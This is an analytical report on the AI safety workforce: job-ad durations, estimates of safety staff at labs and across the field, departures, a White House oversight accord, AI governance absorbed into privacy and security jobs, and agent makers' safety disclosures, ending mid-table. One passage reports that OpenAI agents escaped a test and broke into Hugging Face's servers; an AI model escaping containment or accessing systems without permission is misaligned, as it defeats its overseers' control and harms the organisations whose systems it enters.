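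OpenAI has advertised at least two similar jobs. One, *Research Communications Manager, Safety*, involves promoting its safety research and dealing with journalists. Another, *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations*, since taken down, involved explaining its work against abuse to executives, governments and the public. Marketing Brew connects such ads with recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and found related roles at Anthropic and the AI company Cohere. Anthropic's head of sales narrative is a marketing job whose duties included telling business customers about the "transformative potential of safe AI".

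### How long ads stay open

A count of open roles also depends on how long each ad stays up. One specialist job board checks the career pages of 94 companies every day and keeps a record of ads after they disappear. In August 2026 its owner published results for 500 ads that had opened and closed:

| Type of work | Median days open |
|---|---|
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 19 |
| Alignment and interpretability | 41 |
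| Evaluations and benchmarks | 47 |
| Red-teaming and safeguards | 52 |
| Human data and annotation | 74 |

Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on large amounts of text. The board's owner suggests that post-training jobs close quickly because employers already have candidates in mind, though the data don't show who was hired.

All three safety-related groups stayed open at least twice as long as post-training. This makes them more visible on any given day, because the number of open ads follows a simple rule:

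open ads = new ads per day × average days open

Suppose the labs together post one red-team ad and one post-training ad every two days. If red-team ads stay up for 52 days and post-training ads for 19, about 26 red-team ads and 9.5 post-training ads will be open at a time. Someone who counted the open roles would find about 2.7 times as many for red-teaming, although the labs were advertising both kinds at the same rate.

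Dividing the number of open ads by the average number of days they stay open can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a count found 26 red-team ads and 19 post-training ads, and the division gave 0.5 new red-team ads a day and one new post-training ad a day. The labs would be posting post-training jobs twice as fast, even though the count alone would make red-teaming look like the higher priority.

The factor of 2.7 is only an approximation, because the rule applies to averages and the published figures are medians. Across all types of work, a quarter of the ads closed within 19 days, half within 46, and a quarter were still up after 110. Because some ads stayed up so long, the average could easily be around 100 days, about twice the median. The ratio between red-teaming and post-training would still be 2.7 if the average were the same multiple of the median for both, but the published results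 don't show whether it is.

A few ads stay up far longer. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* first appeared in October 2025 and was still open in late August 2026. OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* was 3.2 years old in August 2026, when it topped FirstIn's list of the longest-running OpenAI ads, and it was still open in October.

An ad open for nearly 1,200 days can badly distort a snapshot because it appears in as many daily counts as about 60 consecutive post-training ads, each open for 19 days. The board that tracks 94 companies left out ads open for more than two years because it assumed their dates were wrong, and it could measure only ads that had already closed. Both limits make safety ads look shorter-lived than they may be.

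FirstIn suggests that a job stays open for months because the bar is high, the pay is wrong or candidates keep saying no. Pay seems an unlikely reason here, since OpenAI offers the same $380,000 to $500,000 in its newer agent-safety ad. OpenAI may instead be using one ad to hire repeatedly, so an old ad could mean either an unfilled job or a steadily growing team.

Employers also repost jobs. Anthropic's March list included a red-team engineer for Safeguards, but its late-April list didn't. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) then appeared as a new ad on 10 July. The titles and dates alone don't show whether Anthropic had filled the first job and wanted a second engineer or was trying again to fill the same one.

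Ads for ordinary jobs seem to close sooner than ads for safety jobs. MobiusEngine's *What job postings say about work* reports that half of new US job ads in its November 2026 data were gone by day 28. The median for red-team and safeguards ads is about twice as long, though the comparison is rough because the two datasets may treat unclosed ads differently. If a lab's sales and finance ads close as quickly as ordinary job ads elsewhere, a snapshot of its career page will overstate safety's share of its new ads.

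The same rule gives a rough estimate of how many safety ads the labs post in a year. The 80,000 Hours board had 95 roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in November 2026. If such ads stay open for 52 to 100 days on average, the three labs post roughly 350 to 670 a year. That is far fewer than the about 19,000 US ads that asked for skills in AI ethics, governance and regulation in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's figures. The two groups are very different, since 80,000 Hours selects jobs focused on the largest risks, while an ad needs only one listed skill to enter the Stanford count. The labs' ads are much more likely to be for dedicated safety roles, but by the broadest definition, most employers asking for this kind of work are outside these three labs.

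## Counts of safety staff at the labs and in the wider field

Outsiders have estimated how many people already work on safety at the labs. For OpenAI, the two main estimates differ about eightfold, probably because they count different kinds of work.

### Olson's count at four labs

The larger estimate comes from a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which Olson (2026) argued that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She called the underlying estimate rough.

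*Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's anonymous summary of the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. The summary also mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, though these figures may come from other reports. If they are part of Olson's count, Anthropic and DeepMind had about 170 between them. The summary mentions no reply from the labs.

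According to Mentat, Olson doesn't disclose the counting method or define a safety role. The definition matters because alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. In Anthropic's job ads from the same month, safety's share ranged from 3% to 15% depending on which of these jobs counted as safety roles.

The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If 30% of employees did technical work on models, including all the safety staff, then safety staff would make up about 11% of the technical staff. Olson's argument is about the balance between safety and making AI more powerful, so the share of technical staff would be more relevant.

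Mentat notes that OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026, and treats this as growth in capability work. But Epoch AI classified 28% of OpenAI's openings that month as sales and related jobs, so any later fall in the share of staff working on safety could partly reflect a larger sales force.

### McAleese's estimate for the whole field

In September 2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Two people who each work half-time on safety count as one FTE.

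McAleese started with a list of organisations known for AI safety work, based partly on data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at its number of safety staff. For the labs, he also used research agendas and publications to work out which teams worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

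The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. Grouping them by type of employer gives this division:

| Employer | Technical safety FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 90 | 15% |
| University research groups | About 130 | 22% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| Non-profits, start-ups and others | About 334 | 55% |

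The last group includes METR (31 FTEs) and Apollo Research (19), which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). In the non-technical list, the labs have 20 of about 490 FTEs, 10 each at OpenAI and DeepMind, while the European AI Office has 50.

By this count, the labs employ a small minority of safety specialists. But most of the others work at organisations that study AI or make policy about it, and few of those are deployers in the usual sense. Neither list includes a bank, an insurer, a hospital or a retailer, though some of these may still have safety staff. McAleese looked for organisations known for AI safety, so the search would probably have missed a bank with a five-person AI red team.

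The organisations McAleese classifies under AI security are the closest to deployers. They have only 21 FTEs in total and include Lakera and Gray Swan AI, which sell protection and testing to companies that use AI. Lakera's whole business is protecting AI applications, yet it accounts for only 3 of the 21, which shows how narrowly McAleese defines safety work.

McAleese's estimate for the field rose from 400 FTEs in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Some of that increase comes from the newer list covering more organisations rather than from hiring. A curve fitted to the 2025 technical list gives growth of 21% a year. At that rate, the 604 technical FTEs would have grown to about 730 by September 2026.

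That growth rate is uncertain because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. For example, DeepMind has 30 safety staff in the model from its founding in 2010. This makes the early field look too large, so the true growth rate may be higher. One commenter suggested that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year. If that is right and safety staff grew by 21% a year, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff would fall by roughly 7–14% a year.

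### Who is missing from McAleese's count

Several readers thought the lab figures were too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's 30. Another was surprised by the small numbers for both Anthropic and DeepMind, and asked how McAleese decided whom to count.

McAleese replied that the estimate covers teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that it could be too low because the labs had grown quickly. McAleese also acknowledged that many other staff might sometimes work on safety. For example, if 200 engineers at Anthropic each spent one day a week on safety, they would add the equivalent of 40 full-time staff and double McAleese's figure for the company.

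A third reader pointed out that McAleese had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the current total might need to be 50–100% higher for the same reason, or about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. That correction is probably too large, because McAleese had raised the earlier figures partly by assuming that organisations had always been their present size, which is not evidence that people were overlooked.

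The non-technical figures may be too high. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 FTEs worked on the governance of highly advanced AI, while the rest studied broader questions in ethics and the humanities. The commenter expected a similar overcount at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and questioned which labs McAleese had included. In the published tables, Anthropic appears only in the technical list and xAI in neither.

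Anthropic's job ads provide a rough check on McAleese's figure of 40. In March 2026 the company had 35 safety openings by the broader definition, enough to almost double a staff of 40. Only six were in alignment and interpretability, the work closest to McAleese's definition, and six openings is much more plausible for a team of that size. So 40 may be about right for full-time alignment and interpretability researchers, but it is almost certainly far too low for everyone at Anthropic who works on safety.

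### Why the two counts differ

Definitions probably also explain most of the gap between McAleese and Olson.

| Lab | McAleese, September 2025 (technical and non-technical) | Olson, March 2026, as Mentat reports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | About 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | Not given |
| Anthropic | 40 | Not given |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 105 | About 373 |

Hiring can't account for much of the difference. At 21% annual growth, 105 people would have become about 115 in the six months between the two counts. A more likely explanation is that Olson's total includes people who work on abuse, safeguards and policy. An anonymous tracker counted 58 trust and safety openings at OpenAI in May 2026, more than twice McAleese's estimate of the company's entire safety staff.

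Even with Olson's larger figure, the labs would employ fewer than half of technical safety specialists. If all 373 did technical safety work and replaced McAleese's 85 technical FTEs at the same labs, the field would have 892 FTEs, about 42% of them at the four labs and Meta. This probably overstates the labs' share, because it counts lab staff by a broader definition than staff elsewhere. McAleese doesn't count, for example, the trust and safety teams that online platforms have long employed.

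The lab count and the field-wide count support different conclusions about how concentrated safety staff are. Most full-time safety researchers seem to work outside the labs, at universities, non-profits and public bodies. Neither count includes engineers and compliance staff at companies that deploy AI who do safety work as part of another job, so neither can show whether those companies have few people doing safety work.

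### Safety's share of published research

Research output is another measure of what the labs' staff work on. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles and dates of 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in a Google DeepMind index that starts in 2023. Finke then used Gemini, Google's language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else.

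Finke then rounded each title's safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results to show how its safety share had changed. The rounding loses some information. A title that Gemini rated 45% likely to be about safety, 30% capabilities and 25% something else would count as non-safety, even though safety was its most likely topic.

The share of publications about safety fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal with OpenAI.

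The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Anthropic publishes many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's collection seems to have missed. Finke also suggests that safety's share of Anthropic's research may not have changed, and that the staff behind products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more. In that case, safety's share of Anthropic's posts could fall even if the company published more safety research.

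The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one would change an average year's share by about 17 percentage points. The analysis also counts every post equally, whether it describes a week's work by two people or a year's work by twenty. Finke considers this equal weighting the analysis's biggest fault, since the three companies also have different standards for what they put on their sites.

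Secrecy creates a bias in the other direction. Labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but they have less reason to hide safety work. Safety's share of their publications could therefore be much higher than its share of their research staff. DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on science, which lowers safety's share of its publications but isn't evidence about the staff who work on its main models.

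Finke thinks a much better measure is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, for the July 2026 grades, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public policies, research and disclosures. The institute also surveyed the companies, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The reviewers can consider safety policies that never appear in a research paper, but their grades can't be converted into numbers of staff.

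### Departures and reorganisations

A staff count describes one moment, while ads cover only part of what happens afterwards:

change in safety staff = new hires + transfers in − departures − transfers out

Job ads cover only new hires. They can increase even when a team shrinks, because a lab that loses ten researchers may advertise for ten replacements. Someone who tracked only the ads would see more demand for safety staff, but filling every opening would only return the team to its earlier size.

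Departures are common enough to affect these counts. In one week in February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI announced they were leaving, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). They included Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. If xAI's safety team really had only two or three people, one resignation would have removed a third or half of it.

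A reorganisation can change a count without anyone changing jobs. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. A researcher who tests defences against jailbreaks might do the same work after the merger, but a count by department could move that person, and any ad for a similar job, from safety to research. A count could also overstate the number of safety staff if a merged team kept "safety" in its name while its members spent more of their time on capabilities.

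A change in safety headcount may not show why staff left. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and called this a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

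The three dismissed researchers equal 1.5% of a safety staff of 200, or 20% of the 15 technical FTEs in McAleese's estimate. These percentages don't reflect the work they were doing. Korbak was in contact with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers also feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, which could make the safety team less effective even if OpenAI replaced all three.

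### The six-company commitment

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that could produce better information about the labs' internal oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

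The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the White House announced dates it had agreed with the signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
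| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

Only the third commitment clearly requires a public announcement. The plans could show what the companies intend to monitor, including whether their models gain access to computer systems "in unexpected ways" (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the size of its team, its auditor's name or the auditor's findings. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

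The internal teams may not add many people either. Under the accord, they check that controls work, which resembles internal auditing more than alignment research. Some labs could rename a team that already does this, while others might transfer staff from security. New hiring would be easier to detect at Nvidia and SpaceX if they started with few safety staff. Even there, no one could tell from a rise in job ads how much a team had grown without knowing its existing size.

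If labs used outside auditors, counts of lab employees would miss more of the safety work, because some of it would move to other organisations' payrolls. The specialist evaluators are small (METR and Apollo Research had 50 FTEs between them in McAleese's count), so six large companies may also turn to accountancy, consulting or security firms. Those firms might then advertise for AI auditors under titles that no count of lab staff or safety non-profits would include.

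Each company could settle much of the disagreement between Olson and McAleese by reporting how many full-time-equivalent staff it employs in alignment research, safety evaluation, red-teaming, safeguards and governance, with outside contractors listed separately. The accord doesn't include this disclosure, and it applies only to companies that train and deploy frontier models. It doesn't commit a bank that builds an agent on one of those models to form a team or hire an auditor.

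## AI oversight added to privacy, legal and security jobs

A bank that builds an agent on a lab's model may ask its privacy lawyers, compliance managers or security engineers to oversee the agent. A search for safety job titles would miss these people. Job ads and surveys suggest that companies that deploy AI assign some governance work this way, but contain much less evidence that these companies have staff who test how an AI system behaves.

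### Privacy job ads from summer 2025

The most detailed evidence concerns privacy jobs. For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 2,254 US ads from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept an ad if its title contained one of their search terms, such as "privacy engineer" or "data protection", and its description mentioned privacy responsibilities. The second condition removed ads that mentioned privacy only in standard passages, such as equal-opportunity statements. They also dropped ads with missing or cut-off descriptions, which left 1,143.

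The title filter was fairly loose. The search terms included "risk and compliance", and the final set contains a tobacco compliance officer and a payment compliance analyst. Another term, "data privacy and ai governance", would bring in ads that are bound to mention AI, though probably not many.

The researchers then used software to search the ads for lists of words and phrases. They built the lists from a US government taxonomy of privacy work, the names of professional certifications, and major data-protection laws. They also read 100 random ads and added terms they had missed. To find mentions of AI, the software looked for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in the descriptions, and for "AI" as a separate word in the titles.

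| What the ad contains | Ads | Share of 1,143 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" | About 583 | 51% |
| The main privacy certification (CIPP) | 373 | 33% |
| Python, a programming language | 96 | 8% |
| "AI" in the job title | 68 | 6% |
| An AI governance certification (AIGP) | 16 | 1.4% |

Yener and colleagues conclude that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy jobs. Their examples include "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance" and "VP, Product Privacy and AI Legal".

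### How the researchers grouped the ads

Their other main evidence comes from a topic model, which sorts documents by their overall wording. The software turns each ad into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for ads with similar meanings. It then groups similar ads into clusters and identifies the words unusually common in each. The researchers reviewed those words and some typical ads, then agreed on a name for each cluster.

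The model grouped the ads into 18 clusters. The two largest were security compliance (20% of ads) and healthcare privacy (18%). "AI" was among the top ten words in only three clusters: data governance (4.9%), AI risk monitoring (3.9%) and legal governance of AI (1.7%). Yener and colleagues see this spread as a sign that AI governance is becoming part of several kinds of privacy work rather than a separate occupation.

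The clusters only partly support the idea that AI oversight is being added to existing jobs. Data governance looks like an established job that now includes some AI. But the clusters for AI risk monitoring and legal governance of AI, which together contain about 64 ads, are the sort that specialist jobs would produce. The model also provides little information about the remaining ads, because a word that appears in half of them doesn't distinguish one cluster from another. Hundreds of ads could mention reviewing AI systems without "AI" becoming a leading word in any cluster.

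Some of the clusters are doubtful. The researchers named one "Data Stewardship", but its leading words include "fiduciary", "estate" and "insurance", which suggest jobs managing family trusts. Another cluster's leading words include "wikimedia", although the researchers had tried to remove employers' names. Company descriptions therefore had at least some influence on the results.

### How many of these ads involve overseeing AI?

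The same problem affects the 51%, which counts any mention of AI, whether or not it describes a duty. It would include a hospital's ad for a privacy officer to review AI tools before doctors use them, and also a software company's ad for a privacy lawyer that calls the company "a leader in artificial intelligence". Only the hospital's ad describes AI governance. The researchers read their 100 ads to improve the word lists, but did not measure how often the software's matches were wrong or irrelevant.

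Across all kinds of US jobs, Indeed Hiring Lab found that about 39% of the ads that mentioned AI either had no clear theme or only referred to recruiting tools. If the same were true of the privacy ads, a rough correction would lower the 51% to about 31%, or roughly 356 ads. Some of those would still be for people who only use AI, such as a lawyer who summarises contracts with it.

The 68 titles containing "AI" give a rough lower figure of 6%, although some of these jobs may not involve governance. The share of these privacy ads with a real AI oversight duty is probably between 6% and 31%. That shows that the combined job exists, but not that it is common. Reading 200 of the 583 ads would narrow the range by estimating the share with an oversight duty to within about seven percentage points.

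Even a precise figure would not show whether employers usually give AI governance to privacy staff or hire specialists. As Yener and colleagues acknowledge, the search required a privacy-related title, so it would miss most ads for an "AI governance manager". They also have only one summer of data and no comparison group of other professional jobs, so they can't tell whether AI duties are growing or are unusually common in privacy work.

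A search for "privacy" in job titles could miss much of the AI governance work in a newer collection of ads. In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) describes public job profiles that IAPP collected from January to July 2026, all of which explicitly called for AI governance work. IAPP sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Casovan doesn't say how many profiles were of each type, but technical and product jobs would rarely have "privacy" in the title.

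The privacy study seems to cover mainly employers that deploy AI systems. The researchers removed employers' names from their results, but 525 of the ads mention HIPAA, the US law on health data. Hospitals and health insurers use AI systems much more often than they train general-purpose models.

### The privacy profession's own surveys

IAPP trains and certifies privacy staff, and it regularly surveys them about their work. In *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024) reported that 55% of privacy functions were responsible for AI governance, as were 69% of chief privacy officers. Another IAPP report, written with the AI governance software company Credo AI, asked which part of the organisation had the main responsibility. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, gave these results from a survey in spring 2024:

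| Function with primary responsibility for AI governance | Share |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% |
| IT | 17% |
| Data governance | 10% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Security | 5% |

Half of the organisations gave the main responsibility for AI governance to privacy, legal, ethics or compliance staff. Only one in twenty gave it to security staff, although more than half of respondents expected their security staff to take on additional AI governance duties.

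A widely repeated figure is that 68% of privacy professionals have AI governance duties. Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* attributes it to IAPP's 2025–26 salary report. But *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a summary by the privacy software vendor Captain Compliance, traces it to the 2024 governance report and says that only 36% of respondents to the newer salary survey had AI responsibilities. Yener and colleagues also cite the 2024 report for a different 68%, the share of companies reporting more demand for people skilled in AI governance and data ethics.

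The 36% is the best recent figure for individuals. It is consistent with the 55%, because a privacy team can be responsible for AI governance while most of its members do other work. Of the people with AI duties, 98% also worked in privacy. This is weak evidence for combined jobs, because IAPP's respondents are mostly privacy professionals and the overlap would be high in any case.

IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) had more than 1,600 respondents, at least 77% of whom held an IAPP certification. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) draws on a 2025 survey of IAPP members that received just over 600 responses. People who respond probably have a particular interest in the subject, and companies with no privacy staff are unlikely to appear. A survey of security chiefs might well put security's share far above 5%.

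The respondents may also judge their own profession kindly. When the privacy function had primary responsibility, 67% were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, significantly more than among other respondents. This figure measures confidence, not compliance, and many of these people were presumably rating their own or their colleagues' work.

*Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) presents results from IAPP's latest governance survey of nearly 600 professionals. The results cover the risks that worry respondents but don't update the shares for AI governance duties. Insufficient budgets were among the main concerns, and LaLonde and Jones report that organisations are giving governance and compliance a lower priority.

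### New duties without new staff

IAPP's surveys help explain why job ads miss this work. In the spring 2024 survey, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, but only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional. Among those already working on it, the share was 10%. IAPP's case studies suggest that many companies start with a written policy and no dedicated employees, then transfer people from fields such as privacy when AI becomes more important to the business.

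An analyst who looked only at job ads would therefore miss most of the organisations that said they were doing the work. The 8% figure covers only those recruiting at one moment, so the share over a full year would be higher, but the gap is too large for timing alone to explain.

Among organisations that spent more than $5 million on AI governance, 38% were recruiting specialists, compared with 6% of those that spent less than $100,000. Ads for AI governance specialists will therefore over-represent big companies, and smaller deployers will look as though they have nobody responsible for it.

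Employers that add AI oversight to existing jobs may still have too few people to do the work. Only 10 of the 671 respondents expected to need no additional AI governance staff over the next year. In January 2026, ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security professionals, reported that the median privacy team among its survey respondents had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Part of that drop may come from a different mix of respondents. The recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) found that only 10% of employers of privacy and AI governance staff were very likely to add permanent staff in 2026.

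If five people on a privacy team each spend half a day a week on AI governance, their combined time equals half a full-time job. A survey would count the team as a privacy function with AI governance duties, the same way it would count a team with ten AI governance specialists.

### Security hiring

Security teams are more likely than privacy or legal teams to have people who can test an AI system by attacking it, but US employers are advertising fewer cybersecurity jobs. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that CyberSN, a cybersecurity recruitment company, counted 235,786 US cybersecurity ads from January to September 2026, down from 320,210 in the same months of 2025.

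The fall is smaller over a longer period. The 2026 total is about 4% below the 244,911 ads in 2024, and the number of ads was almost level across the first three quarters of 2026. CyberSN's researchers say it isn't clear whether employers need fewer security staff or 2025 was an unusual year.

In CyberSN's data, ads for AI security engineers rose by 268%, but Coker doesn't give the number of ads, so the increase may be from a small base. The share of all cybersecurity ads that mention AI or machine learning barely changed, from 15.1% in 2025 to 14.6% in 2026. Because the total number of cybersecurity ads fell, the number mentioning AI or machine learning dropped by about 29%, from roughly 48,400 to 34,400.

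The AI Workforce Consortium, a group founded by Cisco, found a very different trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* reports that 28.5% of cybersecurity ads in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Ads that require AI skills would normally also mention AI, so the consortium's share should be the lower of the two, but it is about twice as high. The two groups must have used different terms or sampled quite different ads. The consortium's figures also cover six other countries and end in March.

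The 14.6% and 28.5% figures don't distinguish jobs that use AI for security work from jobs that protect AI systems. Both figures could include an analyst who uses a language model to sort security alerts, which requires AI skills but doesn't make the company's own AI systems safer. They could also include a security engineer who helps make those systems safer by trying to trick the company's AI customer-service agent into revealing someone's address.

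Some newer jobs clearly belong to safety work. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* describes AI forensics experts, who examine training data and prompt records to investigate AI systems that have failed or caused harm. These roles were barely on the market three years ago. Ads with the related title "digital forensics analyst" grew by 453%, the fastest rise of any job in the analysis, but there are still few of them.

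U.S. evidence that AI security duties are growing within ordinary security jobs is therefore weak. A few specialist titles have grown quickly, but the broad share in CyberSN's data has stayed flat. Some of the change may not appear in job ads. Gu, the security chief for China at the consumer health company Haleon, argues in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that AI is widening security leaders' role in governance, vendor oversight and incident response.

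### Oversight that deployers buy

A deployer can also pay another firm to oversee its AI systems. The risk consultancy Kroll, one of IAPP's case studies, sells AI governance services and has teams that do red-teaming and other offensive security work. Privacy Ref, a smaller privacy consultancy, offers AI assessments and "Fractional AI Governance", in which a client presumably pays for part of a specialist's time.

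Some of these suppliers probably appear in the privacy study. Sixteen of its ads were for privacy consultants, and the top words in the AI risk monitoring cluster include "consulting" and "clients". Some of the apparent demand for AI oversight in privacy jobs may therefore come from firms that sell such oversight.

Job ads are harder to interpret when companies buy oversight from consultancies, because one consultant can work for many clients. Suppose a consultancy posts five ads, hires five red-teamers, and has each of them test the agents of ten different companies a year. Any count of ads by employer would make those 50 companies look as if they had no one testing their agents, because none of them advertised for a tester.

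These examples show that firms offer such services, but not how many deployers buy them or how thorough the work is. A one-off assessment may be out of date as soon as the client changes its agent. Boston Consulting Group compared commercial tools for managing AI risk, found that none met its needs and built its own, according to IAPP. It uses the tool for both its own systems and those it delivers to clients. Specialists in engineering, security, data protection and law record risks and the guardrails they require.

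### What privacy and legal staff can do without engineers

Troester-Falk, founder of the privacy company BlueSky PrivacyStack, suggests that privacy teams sort AI governance tasks into those they can keep, must learn or should pass to colleagues, and those the organisation should buy. Privacy staff already know how to assess risks, check vendors, document decisions and handle incidents. They need to learn how AI changes familiar questions. For example, if a customer asks a company to delete personal data that a vendor used to train a model, deleting the database record may not remove the data's influence on the model.

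Troester-Falk assigns technical work to teams other than privacy. Data scientists should test for bias, security staff should test for attacks such as prompt injection, and engineers should build the controls on agents. Privacy staff can require a test and ask for the results, but they shouldn't be expected to design or run it.

Suppose a hospital buys an agent that reads patients' messages and books their appointments. The work might divide like this:

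| Stage | Privacy, legal or compliance staff | Engineers or security testers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vendor | Ask whether the vendor trains models on patients' messages, and limit this in the contract | Check what data the agent actually sends to the vendor |
| Before launch | Decide which records the agent may open | Set those limits in software and try to get around them |
| In use | Write rules for when a person must take over | Monitor the agent's actions and repeat the tests after each update |
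| After a leak | Decide whom the hospital must notify | Find out how it happened and fix the cause |

A privacy officer might find a serious fault in an AI agent by typing in a few trick messages. But finding rare failures often means running thousands of varied messages and checking what the agent did each time. That usually takes someone who can write code and has access to the agent's logs and permissions.

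Few of the privacy ads were aimed at people who can program. Only 28 of the 1,143 were for privacy engineers, and about one in twelve mentioned Python. Some people hired for the other jobs will be able to program anyway, and a lawyer can work with an engineer already on staff. IAPP also notes that some organisations were hiring in 2024 for new skills such as red-teaming, though it doesn't say how many.

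Passing the tests to a technical team works only if the organisation has one with enough time. Troester-Falk writes that in many organisations the machine-learning group is small and overloaded, and AI security may have no staff. The work then often goes to the privacy team by default. At the hospital, the privacy officer might have to approve the agent based on the vendor's own account of its testing.

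## What makers and users of AI agents report about testing them

Some companies publish information about their safety tests, which provides a check on job ads and staff counts. Among makers of AI agents, the large AI companies publish the most, and companies that sell agent-building platforms publish much less. Surveys suggest that only a minority of the organisations that use AI test it regularly or have designated staff for its responsible use.

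### How the AI Agent Index works

In February 2026, a group of mostly university researchers published the most detailed comparison of agent makers. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, describe 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates and then applied three sets of criteria:

- **Agency:** The agent had to do most of a task by itself, pursue a broad goal through at least three uses of tools, make changes in its environment and adapt to new tasks.
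- **Impact:** The product or its maker had to be prominent. For example, a maker worth at least $1 billion qualified.
- **Practicality:** Anyone had to be able to use the agent for general purposes without programming skills. This excluded agents built only for coding or legal work.

Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants, five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 are enterprise platforms where businesses set up agents for jobs such as sales and customer support.

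Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources such as product documentation, and a colleague reviewed every entry. Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), the risks the company evaluated, its internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The researchers did not test the agents themselves. They wrote "None" only if they confirmed that something was absent, and "None found" if they found no public information.

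Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. Most entries therefore depend on what outsiders could find.

### What agent makers disclose

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for more than half of the safety fields:

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
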